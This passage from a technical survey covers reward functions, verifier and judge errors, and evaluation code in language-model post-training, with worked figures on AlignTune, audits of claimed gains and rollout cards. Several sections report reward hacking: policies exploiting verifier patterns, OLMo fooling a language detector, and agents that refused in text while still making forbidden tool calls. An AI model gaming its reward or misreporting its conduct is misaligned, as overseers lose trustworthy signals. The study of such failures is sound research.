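The permitted error is 0.9 for a reference of 9,000, so 9,001 fails, but it is 1 for a reference of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. In Xin's tests, the cascade accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The other three configurations accepted none at any size. An average error rate would hide this threshold.

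On answers that models actually produce, rule-based verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject a fair number of correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the rule verifiers of verl, Qwen-Math and Hugging Face. According to the summary of its results in Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, at least 99 per cent of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct. They accepted 86 to 93 per cent of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers to general science questions, where wording varies more. *TinyV* (2025) examined about 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5 per cent were correct. The main cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary words in the response or the reference answer.

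Unit tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a wrong program can pass a small set of tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3 per cent of a base model's programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests also had errors.

Two teams could both describe their reward as "a format reward" but update a model in opposite directions on the same response, if only one of them gives partial credit. The *Rewards API* of Agent-Tunix, a small training toolkit, defines a format reward of 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a group of four responses contains one perfect match, one partial match and two failures. With partial credit, the mean reward is 0.375 and the partial match has an unscaled advantage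 of +0.125. With an all-or-nothing reward, the mean is 0.25 and the partial match has an advantage of −0.25.

### Reward models and model judges

A reward model's name leaves at least four settings open:

- The checkpoint matters because developers can replace the weights under the same name, and because scores shift between training seeds, as in the TL;DR experiment.
- The chat template has to match the one used in the reward model's training. With different markers, the network still outputs a number, but there is no reason to trust it.
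- The score position can shift. If a template adds a line break after the end-of-text token and the code reads the last position, it gets the score for the line break.
- Normalisation covers any shifting, scaling or clipping of the raw score.

The effect of normalisation depends on the rest of the algorithm. In GRPO with scaled advantages and a single reward, adding 3 to every score or doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. In PPO with the KL penalty in the reward, doubling the scores has roughly the same effect as halving $\beta$. A team can guard against mistakes in all four settings by publishing the reward model's scores for a few fixed prompts and responses.

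A model judge is a language model that receives a prompt with grading instructions and returns a verdict. A reward based on that verdict depends on the exact instructions, the judge's version and sampling settings, and the code that reads its reply. A company that hosts the judge can change the model without changing the model's name. The reward also needs a rule for replies that the code can't read, and different rules can produce different rewards. Masters and colleagues found that one evaluation library, OpenAI Evals, gives some invalid judge replies a fixed score, while another, Inspect AI, reports an error by default.

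Judges can be much less accurate than rules on simple answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* compared the two on 500 mathematics problems answered by Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 | 0 |
| Language model | 81 | 168 |

The language model judge was wrong on 249 of the 500 items, about the same error rate as tossing a coin. In one case it accepted a garbled response with empty answer boxes when the correct answer was −50. Other judges do far better, so this result reflects that judge and its prompt more than the whole approach.

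The choice of judge makes a large difference. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols or generic opening phrases, with no solution, 80.6 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6 per cent of the time. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM erred in the opposite direction, accepting only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2 per cent of correct ones. On difficult rubric items, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56 to 85 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they make many of the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

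### What reward errors do to training

Suppose that a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of $1-\rho^-$, and a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$. The gap between them is

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the verifier accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The gap of 0.5 is half of what a perfect verifier would give, so learning would probably be slower. If the gap falls to zero, the average reward no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and if it falls below zero, wrong answers receive more reward on average.

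This calculation assumes random errors. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B trained with reversed rewards on 40 per cent of its questions reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4. The type of error also matters. In code generation with $J$ at 0.3, training reached 16.0 per cent when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 per cent when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 per cent with clean rewards.

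Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage, because the policy can learn the pattern. In controlled arithmetic tasks, a verifier that wrongly rewarded responses with the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When the verifier instead wrongly rewarded responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. In another run, with a language model as judge, 94 per cent of outputs ended up as the phrase "Thought Process:".

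Rejections that follow a pattern are often less harmful. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. OLMo learned an easier workaround, inserting repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Training took longer but didn't collapse. If a verifier rejects every answer on one subject, however, the policy cannot avoid the rejections this way and gets no useful signal on that subject.

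Two verifiers can therefore have the same error rate and produce very different runs. The ordinary mistakes of rule-based mathematics checkers have a smaller measured effect. *TinyV* used a small language model to reconsider answers that the rules had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the average result from 51.8 to 54.5 and made each training step 6 per cent slower. A difference of that size wouldn't ruin a run, but it could easily be as large as the gain a paper claims for a new algorithm.

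A higher benchmark score is weak evidence that the reward code works. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the remaining text for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gain to clipping or to the model's existing ability, and the cause remains unresolved. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so it is unclear how far their results apply to other models.

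### AlignTune's registry and composite rewards

AlignTune puts reward functions in a layer separate from the trainers. Each one is a Python class whose `compute` method takes a text and returns a number. A registry links names such as `length` or `math_correctness` to these classes, so users can select a reward by name in a configuration. Other toolkits have similar designs. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, on the reward system of its OpenEnv library, explains that developers used to invent a separate interface for each environment, so people had to copy and paste code to reuse a reward.

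Lyngkhoi and colleagues claim 43 built-in reward functions, but their catalogue lists 39. A listing on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives the number as "27+". The numbers may come from different versions, or the catalogue may be incomplete. Someone who wants to reuse a reward needs the list for the version the experiment used.

`compute` requires only the text to be scored. The prompt and reference answer are optional arguments, although a function can hardly judge `relevance` without the prompt. Two trainers can therefore call the same function on the same response and get different scores if only one passes the prompt.

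AlignTune can also add several rewards together with weights. The paper's example gives length a weight of 0.3, sentiment 0.4 and safety 0.3. Take two responses with these component scores:

| Response | Length | Sentiment | Safety | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

B wins. If another version of the toolkit scores length from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the length scores become 1.8 and 0.8, and A wins by 0.92 to 0.82, even though the weights in the configuration haven't changed. If these two responses form a GRPO group and the code divides by the sample standard deviation, the winner gets an advantage of +0.71 and the loser −0.71 in both versions, so the change of scale reverses the update.

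Safety has 30 per cent of the total weight but doesn't affect this comparison, because both responses score 1.0 on it. A response with perfect scores for length and sentiment but a safety score of zero would get 0.70, the same as B. A weighted sum can't make safety a requirement, so anyone who wants that needs a separate rule.

AlignTune's reward configuration includes a weight, a normalisation mode and a threshold, so a complete saved file could record the scale of each component. The paper's code example for a composite reward gives only the weights.

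### Training a neural reward model on rule-based scores

In the paper's example of AlignTune's reward model pipeline, the dialogue model DialoGPT learns to predict the weighted sum of the length, sentiment and safety scores. PPO then uses its predictions as the reward.

The network fits into PPO code that expects a reward model, and one pass through it may be faster than running several slow checks. It can also give a graded score where the original rule gives only 0 or 1.

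But a network trained on rule scores learns nothing about what people want beyond what the rules measure. Human preference pairs can reflect qualities nobody has written down, such as whether an explanation answers the question the reader really had. The network also adds prediction errors that the policy may learn to exploit. In the example above, A scores only 0.05 below B, so if the network overestimates A by 0.03 and underestimates B by 0.03, it will rank A above B.

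Replacing the composite with a network also makes the reward harder to inspect and change. Anyone can read the composite's three functions and three weights, and can change a weight by editing one number. Making the same change in the neural version requires retraining the network, and another team then needs its checkpoint, tokenizer and normalisation to reproduce the reward.

AlignTune's validator compares the trained network with what the paper calls "ground-truth reward functions", which are the same rules that supplied its training scores. High agreement shows that the network copied the rules well, but does not show whether people would agree with them. Lyngkhoi and colleagues also describe a check that the policy and reward model come from compatible model families, yet their example pairs a DialoGPT reward model with a TinyLlama policy.

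*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) warns that reward models trained on human preferences tend to overfit response length, formatting and annotators' biases, and need many comparisons. For a measurable requirement, such as valid Python syntax, a direct rule is better than either kind of network.

### The reward in AlignTune's GRPO experiment

AlignTune's GRPO benchmark trains Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, with four responses to each problem. The appendix describes a reward with a weight of 1.0 for a correct boxed answer, a weight of 0.5 for step-by-step reasoning, and a penalty for responses with no boxed answer. Lyngkhoi and colleagues don't give the size of the penalty or explain how the code detects reasoning.

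The missing penalty can change what the model learns. Suppose that all four responses to a problem show reasoning. One has the correct answer in a box, two have wrong answers in boxes, and one has no box. If $p$ is the penalty, the rewards are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and $0.5-p$. Dividing by the sample standard deviation gives these advantages:

| Response | $p=0.1$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in a box | +1.49 | +1.22 |
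| Wrong answer in a box (two responses) | −0.43 | 0 |
| No box | −0.63 | −1.22 |

With a small penalty, training discourages the two wrong answers. At a penalty of 1, it neither discourages nor reinforces them, and mostly teaches the model to box its answers. A penalty above 1 would reinforce the wrong answers in this group. The experiment limits sequences to 832 tokens, so a solution cut off before its final answer would presumably incur the penalty too.

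The reasoning test matters most when every response in a group is wrong. If four responses are all boxed but wrong, and two pass the test, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. After scaling, the advantages are +0.87 for the two that pass and −0.87 for the others. A weight of 0.05 would produce the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the rewards. The test therefore determines the whole update in such groups, and the published weight of 0.5 doesn't limit its influence. The model learns to write whatever the test checks for, such as the words "Step 1" or equations.

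It is unclear how often this happened. GSM8K is fairly easy for a model of this kind, so many groups will contain at least one correct answer, and a sensible reasoning test may have agreed with correctness most of the time. GSM8K's answers are whole numbers, so the code doesn't have to match equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5, although it still has to handle "$18" and "1,200". Another team could probably get a similar final accuracy with its own version of the reward, but it couldn't reproduce the training curve from the appendix or know whether a difference came from the backend or the penalty.

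Stating such penalties precisely is particularly important when they are part of the method. For medical question answering, *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) penalises responses that give an answer without reasoning or use a non-standard format to exploit the reward. Its claim that this reduces exploitation depends on exactly how the penalties are defined.

### What a named reward can guarantee

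A named reward can guarantee that two runs called the same function, that the function computes what its name suggests, and that its score tracks what people want.

A registry is a good way to check that two runs called the same reward function. It needs to record the function's name and settings, the toolkit version, and any optional inputs the trainer passes. A hash of the source code would make the record more reliable. If the function calls another model, the record must also identify that model.

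A reward function's name may not match what it measures, even when everyone runs the same code. To show how users add their own reward, Lyngkhoi and colleagues register a function that returns 0.8 for every text. They call it "custom", but a user could register the same code as "clinical_quality", and the registry would still retrieve it reliably. Tests can expose such a mismatch when the property is narrow. For example, a developer can give `math_correctness` the pairs "1/2" and "0.5", or 10,000 and 10,001, and compare the results with the documentation.

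AlignTune's catalogue also includes a reward named `honesty`, which is much harder to test. Honesty usually means saying what one believes, and a function that receives only text can't tell an honest mistake from a lie. The AlignTune paper doesn't define this reward or give a formula for it. ModelScope's *Ready-to-use Rewards*, the documentation for a toolkit called RM Gallery, defines honesty as answering truthfully and without bias. It also lists a factuality check under honesty, whereas AlignTune lists `factuality` and `hallucination` as separate rewards. Two teams that train for "honesty", one with each toolkit, may therefore be training for different things.

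Rewards for qualities other than honesty have the same problem. In sample code from Fireworks AI's *Advanced Reward Functions*, the "helpfulness" score is 40 per cent keyword overlap with the question, 30 per cent whether there is a direct answer and 30 per cent whether there is an explanation. A response can repeat the question's words, give a wrong answer with a wrong explanation and still score well. Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* has a sample domain-specific reward that gives 0.5 for a keyword, 0.3 for a length between 50 and 200 characters and 0.2 for an exact match with the expected answer. A wrong answer of the right length with the keyword gets 0.8, while a correct answer that is too short and lacks the keyword gets 0.2. Both samples are meant for teaching, but people tend to copy such code.

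Even if `medical_accuracy` could check every medical statement against a perfect reference book, it might still give full marks to a correct description of migraine when the patient's symptoms called for an ambulance. *ClinAlign* (2026) argues that even helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are too coarse as goals for clinical use, because the right response depends on things like urgency and uncertainty. Neither a registry nor a unit test can establish that a score reflects what people want from a response. Developers would have to compare the scores with clinicians' judgments, ideally on responses from the trained model, since it may have learned to exploit the function.

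A study of medical rubrics (lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one) in Gupta and Joshi's survey shows that checking criteria correctly isn't enough. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't really meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a strong judge, that share didn't grow, and the scores followed the rubric much better. But when other language-model judges compared the responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The strong judge had made the scoring more accurate without correcting the choice of criteria. Because the comparison used only language models, it isn't evidence of what patients or doctors would prefer. The same problem can occur with simpler rewards. Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

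A registry is still useful. When reward code sits inside the trainer, a reader may not know that the reward includes a length bonus. With named components, a developer who finds a bug in `sentiment` can search for every run that used it, and a researcher can set the weight of `length` to zero and rerun the experiment to measure its effect. Both are possible even if the names are misleading, as long as the code is available. Readers can also question AlignTune's format penalty only because Lyngkhoi and colleagues list the parts of the reward.

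Registering reward functions under separate names can also preserve important differences between them. The registry documented in *maxent_grpo.rewards.basic* (d'Aliberti, 2025) includes a function that mirrors the mathematics grader of OAT, another training codebase. A team repeating an OAT experiment can select that grader and test a supposedly better one separately.

Teams could do much of this auditing without new training runs if they saved every response with its score on each reward component. A reader who suspected that the length component was scaled wrongly could halve the length scores, recompute the composite scores and count how many rankings changed.

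## Evaluation code and the scores it produces

After training, the evaluation code applies a chat template, samples responses, extracts answers and grades them. Each step has its own settings, which together can change a model's score by more than the intended gain from training, even when the weights stay the same.

### One question from prompt to score

A benchmark might include the question "A bag holds three red and three blue marbles. What is the probability of drawing a red one?", with the reference answer "1/2". The evaluation code first builds a prompt. It may apply the model's chat template or send bare text, and it may add a system prompt, such as an instruction to put the final answer in `\boxed{}`. It may also place solved problems before the question, which is called few-shot prompting ("5-shot" means five solved problems). These examples show an untuned model what kind of answer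 to give.

The wording of the template can change scores considerably. In their catalogue of conflicting scores, Masters and colleagues cite differences of up to 24.6 points between templates for Mistral-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

The code then samples a response. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make other tokens more likely. A second setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of both settings on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing only the temperature, in steps from 0 to 1, moved scores on mathematics benchmarks by up to 15 points, and changing only top-p moved them by up to 8.

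Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. The team recommends using each model's best temperature. That is reasonable if the search uses questions outside the test, but picking the best of 11 temperatures on the test itself inflates the score.

Published models differ in nearly all of these settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues list what each team used for the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, including:

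| Model | Evaluation code | Temperature | Token limit | Responses per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | not stated | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | verl | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Evalchemy | 0.7 | 32,768 | 5 |
| s1.1-7B | lm-eval | 0 | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMR | custom | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | custom | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |

A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before it answers would get no credit under Oat-Zero's response-length limit. The 64 responses for s1.1-7B should be nearly identical because they were generated at temperature 0, so they test the model less thoroughly than their number suggests. Oat-Zero-7B, the Dr. GRPO model, scored 43.3 per cent based on a single response to each of 30 questions.

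Hardware may also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this variation could be chance, since scores also vary considerably between seeds on the same machine.

If a model ends its response with "so the probability is 0.5", a parser that looks for a boxed answer finds nothing. If the parser does extract the 0.5, the code still has to check whether it equals the reference answer, 1/2. Evaluation scripts differ in how they do this, in the same ways as verifiers used as rewards. According to Masters and colleagues, OpenAI's simple-evals uses a language model for this check, while Hugging Face's lighteval uses a program that rewrites expressions in a standard form and may not treat the two as equal.

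Evaluation programs can score the same multiple-choice test in different ways. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, simple-evals searches the model's response for a letter and marks it wrong if it finds none. The usual lm-eval version doesn't read a written answer, but compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. A model that would hedge in free text ("it could be B or C") can therefore be marked wrong by simple-evals and right by lm-eval. Masters and colleagues inferred this from the code and did not run both programs on the same model, so it is unclear how often the difference affects scores.

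Some attempts can't be scored because a server times out or a judge's reply is unreadable. MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, uses a language model as judge. If its code can't find a rating in the judge's reply, it records −1 and later leaves that item out of the average. If 70 ratings average 8 and another 10 replies are unreadable, the published score is 8.0, whereas counting those 10 as zeros would give 7.0.

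A team also has to choose which checkpoint to evaluate. AlignTune's reinforcement learning trainers track the best metric so far, which makes it easy to select the highest-scoring checkpoint. But if 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. A team can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

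### How better formatting can look like better reasoning

Papers on post-training usually report a score before and after training. If the evaluation code often fails to recognise the original model's correct answers, training can raise the score just by teaching the model to write answers that the code can read.

Let $a$ be the share of questions that a model solves, and $f$ the share of its correct solutions that the parser can read. If the parser never accepts a wrong answer, the measured score is

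$$s = a f$$

Suppose the base model solves 60 per cent of the problems but puts only 70 per cent of its correct answers in a box. Its score is 42 per cent. After reinforcement learning it solves 63 per cent and boxes 98 per cent of the correct answers, so its score is 61.7. The gain splits into two parts:

$$s_1 - s_0 = f_1(a_1 - a_0) + a_0(f_1 - f_0)$$

The gain in ability contributes 0.98 × 3 = 2.9 points, and the gain in formatting contributes 60 × 0.28 = 16.8 points. A paper that reports all 19.7 points as an improvement in mathematical reasoning would overstate that improvement by 16.8 points.

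Reinforcement learning can easily produce this kind of gain. If the training verifier also requires a boxed answer, a correct answer without a box gets no reward, and the model learns to box its answers long before it learns any new mathematics. Formatting may also explain part of the improvement in Qwen models trained on random rewards, though this is disputed.

Base models are especially easy to underestimate because they continue text and have not learned to answer questions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, gives an example of a model that continues a multiple-choice question with a wrong letter and then explains, as a textbook might, why that letter is wrong. Code that reads only the first letter records a reasoning error, even though the model may have produced plausible teaching material.

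Reliable formatting is still useful, because a program that reads a model's output needs the answer in a predictable place, but it is a mistake to describe improved formatting as better reasoning. To check whether formatting explains a gain, a team can give the base model worked examples and a clear format instruction, use a more tolerant parser, and report how many responses the parser could not read. It can also train a second model with a reward for formatting alone, which shows how much of the gain is possible without rewarding correct answers.

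### Audits of claimed gains

In May 2025, Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay examining seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), they found that the papers gave the original models significantly lower scores than others had already reported. The claimed improvements disappeared when measured against the higher scores.

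This is a serious problem for those papers, but the training may still have had an effect. The published baseline and the trained model's score may come from different prompts and token limits, so the difference between them can overstate or understate that effect. The cleanest check is to evaluate both models with the same code, using a prompt that suits each.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They fixed the software in a container, ran published models through lighteval with vLLM, and averaged over several seeds. The 1.5-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning scored well below their published results on AIME 2024. Their remaining gains over the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, were within the range of that model's own scores across runs. The promising results originally reported for the Open-RS models did not replicate.

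Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math base models produced larger gains, but the resulting models often scored below Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. OpenReasoner-Zero was a consistent exception. Many of the models trained with reinforcement learning also scored much lower on AIME 2025 than on the older problem set, which suggests that their developers had fitted their choices to the older set. Models trained with SFT had smaller drops.

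The audit is convincing about the published numbers because it used the same setup throughout and released its prompts and outputs, but it is less conclusive about the methods. With 30 questions, a real gain of three or four points could easily be indistinguishable from noise. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because SFT models such as s1.1 and OpenThinker were trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their advantage may come from that teacher as much as from SFT. Prabhu worked on both this audit and the essay, so the two are not fully independent.

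A benchmark can also be a poor measure even when everyone runs it correctly. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions with reinforcement learning on its test questions. Training on the test questions should give an unfair advantage, yet the scores were nearly the same. The researchers conclude that such benchmarks can't distinguish further progress. The models' skill seems to have been narrow, because they struggled with other kinds of questions, other difficulty levels and problems with counterfactual premises. Without those results, the small gap could have meant simply that what the models learned from one set of questions carried over to similar ones.

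A team can also misjudge its own work when the test set is small. Verma describes comparing models on 36 samples and seeing their ranking change when the evaluation grew to 500. With 36 questions, each is worth 2.8 points, so a two-question lead looks like a substantial improvement.

Researchers are still trying to separate the effects of format and ability on benchmark scores. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines this question on benchmarks outside the training domain, where readers are especially tempted to interpret an apparent gain as general reasoning.

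### What Masters and colleagues found in 50 repositories

Much of this argument would be easier to settle if teams published their models' responses along with the scores. Masters and colleagues propose a standard format for this, called a rollout card. They designed it for agents, which use tools over many steps, but it also works for single answers.

One study examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluation, including TRL, verl, OpenRLHF and lm-eval, to see what happens when a response fails, a judge crashes or the code can't read an answer. None reports the number of failed or skipped attempts next to the main score. The study counts one repository twice because two of its tests behave differently, which gives 51 entries. In 11 of these, serious failures silently change the score. In 31, failures disappear without a visible count, and in the other nine the code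 logs them somewhere else.

The audit covers the code's default behavior and doesn't measure how often failures happen. If a server fails on two questions in a thousand, the score barely changes, but a reader can't tell whether it failed on two or two hundred.

The team also lists 37 cases in which two reporting rules conflict, of which 22 concern task success, nine costs or token counts, and six timing, but only five of the cases hold the output itself fixed. One of those five is a 15.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, between SWE-agent and Agentless, two programs that both use GPT-4o but wrote different patches. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 bugs and Agentless for four. Leaving out the missing patches means dividing SWE-agent's successes by 450 and Agentless's by 496, instead of both by 500, which narrows the gap to 13.3 points. The reporting rule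 therefore accounts for 2.3 points, and most of the rest presumably reflects real differences between the two programs.

The regrading experiments are better evidence. Here the team took outputs that others had published and changed only the rule that turns them into a score:

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | code that extracts and runs the answer | 0.6 points |
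| GPQA | code that extracts the answer | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | rule-based grader or language model judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | final state of the database or the sequence of tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | what counts as a pass | 20.9 |

On τ-bench, the choice of grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest change was on MLE-Bench, where 34.2 per cent of submissions beat the median competitor and 13.3 per cent earned a gold medal. Those shares should differ because they measure different levels of performance. The gap shows that "pass rate" needs a definition, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the grading.

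The effect was small on the two tests that most resemble ordinary post-training benchmarks. This is consistent with the much larger differences between prompts and temperatures, because changing those settings changes the response itself, while regrading a fixed response can only reveal the effect of parsing and grading.

### What a rollout card contains and costs

A rollout card is a folder with a description of the run, five lists of records and any large attachments. The records cover the model's messages and tool calls, the results it received, the tasks and their dependencies, status changes, and notes. A failed attempt stays in the record with its status. For a mathematics benchmark, the main contents would be the final prompt, the full response and the outcome.

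The card also lists each rule that produced a published score, with its version and settings. Each rule has a "drops manifest" that records which data the rule read, filtered out or ignored. For instance, if a score uses only the final answer, the manifest lists timing and tool calls as ignored. Readers who need those can find them in the full record.

Researchers can use such records to answer questions that the original researchers never asked. GAP, a safety benchmark, reports whether an agent's written reply refuses a harmful request. Masters and colleagues used its published data to look at the agents' actions as well. Of 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 included a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the agent had visibly refused in writing. They needed no new model runs because GAP's developers had published labels for both the text and the tool calls.

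Storage costs depend mainly on the task:

| Published records | Number of runs | Total size | Size per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28,084 | 51 MB | 1.8 KB |
| GPQA | 600 | 3.2 MB | 5.3 KB |
| τ-bench | 1,980 | 180 MB | 91 KB |
| MAESTRO (teams of agents) | 1,056 | 4,250 MB | 4,025 KB |

A long mathematical solution of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 KB as plain text. Ten responses of that length to each of 500 questions would take about 200 MB before compression, which is negligible next to the model's weights.

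Labour is probably the larger expense. Someone has to write an adapter that converts each program's logs into the standard format, and check the result. The team supplies software for exporting and validating cards but doesn't report how long either task takes. Someone also has to decide what to remove from records that contain private data, copyrighted text or test answers that shouldn't become public. The format lets them record what is missing and why.

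A team can still publish a card for only its best run or choose a flattering metric. The card only lets readers recalculate the scores of the runs it contains.

### What evaluation harnesses standardise

Shared harnesses address the same problem by giving everyone the same evaluation code. In lm-eval, a task definition specifies the dataset, the prompt, how the code obtains an answer, and the metric. OLMES, a standard from Ai2, covers the prompt format, the choice of worked examples, how the code adjusts probabilities for answers of different lengths, and whether the model picks a letter or completes a text.

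Shared evaluation code removes a lot of accidental variation. Two teams that run the same task with the same settings no longer have to guess each other's prompt or write their own parser. Baselines are also easier to check, because anyone with the weights can rerun them. However, an error in a task definition affects everyone who uses it.

However, naming the harness doesn't fully specify how a score was produced. A score reported as "MMLU with lm-eval" could come from any of more than 12 variants, according to Masters and colleagues. They also report that lm-eval's versions of GPQA include some with worked examples and some that have the model reason first.

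A single task can also produce more than one score. For some multiple-choice tasks, lm-eval reports both plain accuracy and a length-adjusted version. Suppose the question is "What is steel?" and the model assigns log-probabilities of −4 to "iron" and −13.5 to "an alloy of iron and carbon". Plain accuracy uses "iron" as the model's answer because −4 is higher. The length-adjusted version divides these values by the answers' lengths, 4 and 27 characters, which gives −1.0 and −0.5, so it uses the correct answer. Both rules are valid, but researchers have to report which one they used.

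Long prompts cause a less visible difference in scores. If a prompt exceeds the model's limit, lm-eval cuts off the beginning, logs a warning and counts the result as usual. The beginning typically holds the instructions or the first worked examples, so a "5-shot" score may include questions for which the model saw only three examples.

The same benchmark name can refer to different evaluations. The same LLaMA-65B weights scored 63.7 on 5-shot MMLU with the original Berkeley code and 48.8 with lm-eval. Meta's MMLU-Pro score for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, obtained with step-by-step reasoning, differs by about 18.5 points from the score on Hugging Face's leaderboard. "MATH" sometimes means the full test set and sometimes a 500-problem subset.

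The score also depends on how the evaluation code averages results across subjects. If a model gets 90 per cent on a subject with 100 questions and 60 per cent on one with 900, it has answered 63 per cent of all the questions correctly, but the mean of the two subject scores is 75 per cent. Meta's documents for Llama 3.1 use both kinds of average in different places.

To specify how a score was produced, a paper needs to report the harness version, the exact task and its version, the number of worked examples, the chat template and system prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit, the metric and the software that ran the model. Publishing the full command and the saved responses provides most of this information with little effort.

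### AlignTune's evaluation module

AlignTune includes an interface to lm-eval for standard benchmarks such as MMLU, and its own evaluation code for tasks such as mathematics, programming and text generation. It can run generated programs in a sandbox with a time limit. Users describe an evaluation in a typed `EvalConfig` object, much as they describe a training run.

This makes it easy to evaluate the model with the same settings before and after training, which rules out one common source of unfair comparisons. The GSM8K example from Lyngkhoi and colleagues specifies the model, the test split, a batch size of 8, a temperature of 0.1, a maximum length of 512 and a metric called `math_accuracy`. It uses 100 of the 1,319 test problems.

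The example doesn't specify which 100 problems to use, a seed, a system prompt, any worked examples or how `math_accuracy` finds an answer. In the paper's GRPO experiment, the system prompt told the model to put its answer in a box, and training rewarded it for doing so. If the metric also looks for a box, the original model needs the same instruction for the comparison to be fair. Lyngkhoi and colleagues don't say whether it received that instruction. Even if it did, the original model may use the box less often, so it would help to report how many answers the metric can't read for each model.

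The token limits don't match either. Training allowed sequences of up to 832 tokens, but the evaluation stops at 512, so it could cut off the end of a solution that fit within the training limit. The printed example may only illustrate the interface, in which case readers don't have the configuration that produced the published accuracy.

### AlignTune's finance results

The paper's most striking claim comes from two customer service tasks, one in wealth management and one in retail banking. Lyngkhoi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example conversations from the data company Bitext and tested it on unseen questions from the same datasets. They compared each response with the dataset's reference answer using several measures of similarity. Among these were BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words:

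| Model | Wealth: BLEU | Wealth: BERTScore | Banking: BLEU | Banking: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 0.029 | 0.834 | 0.027 | 0.839 |
| Base, two examples | 0.040 | 0.844 | 0.027 | 0.834 |
| After SFT | 0.269 | 0.913 | 0.269 | 0.915 |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.269 | 0.914 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5, two examples | 0.122 | 0.876 | 0.014 | 0.848 |

Lyngkhoi and colleagues conclude that a small specialised model can significantly outperform much larger general ones in fields like wealth management. Whether the scores support this depends on what BLEU measures. Its usual form is

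$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1, e^{1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

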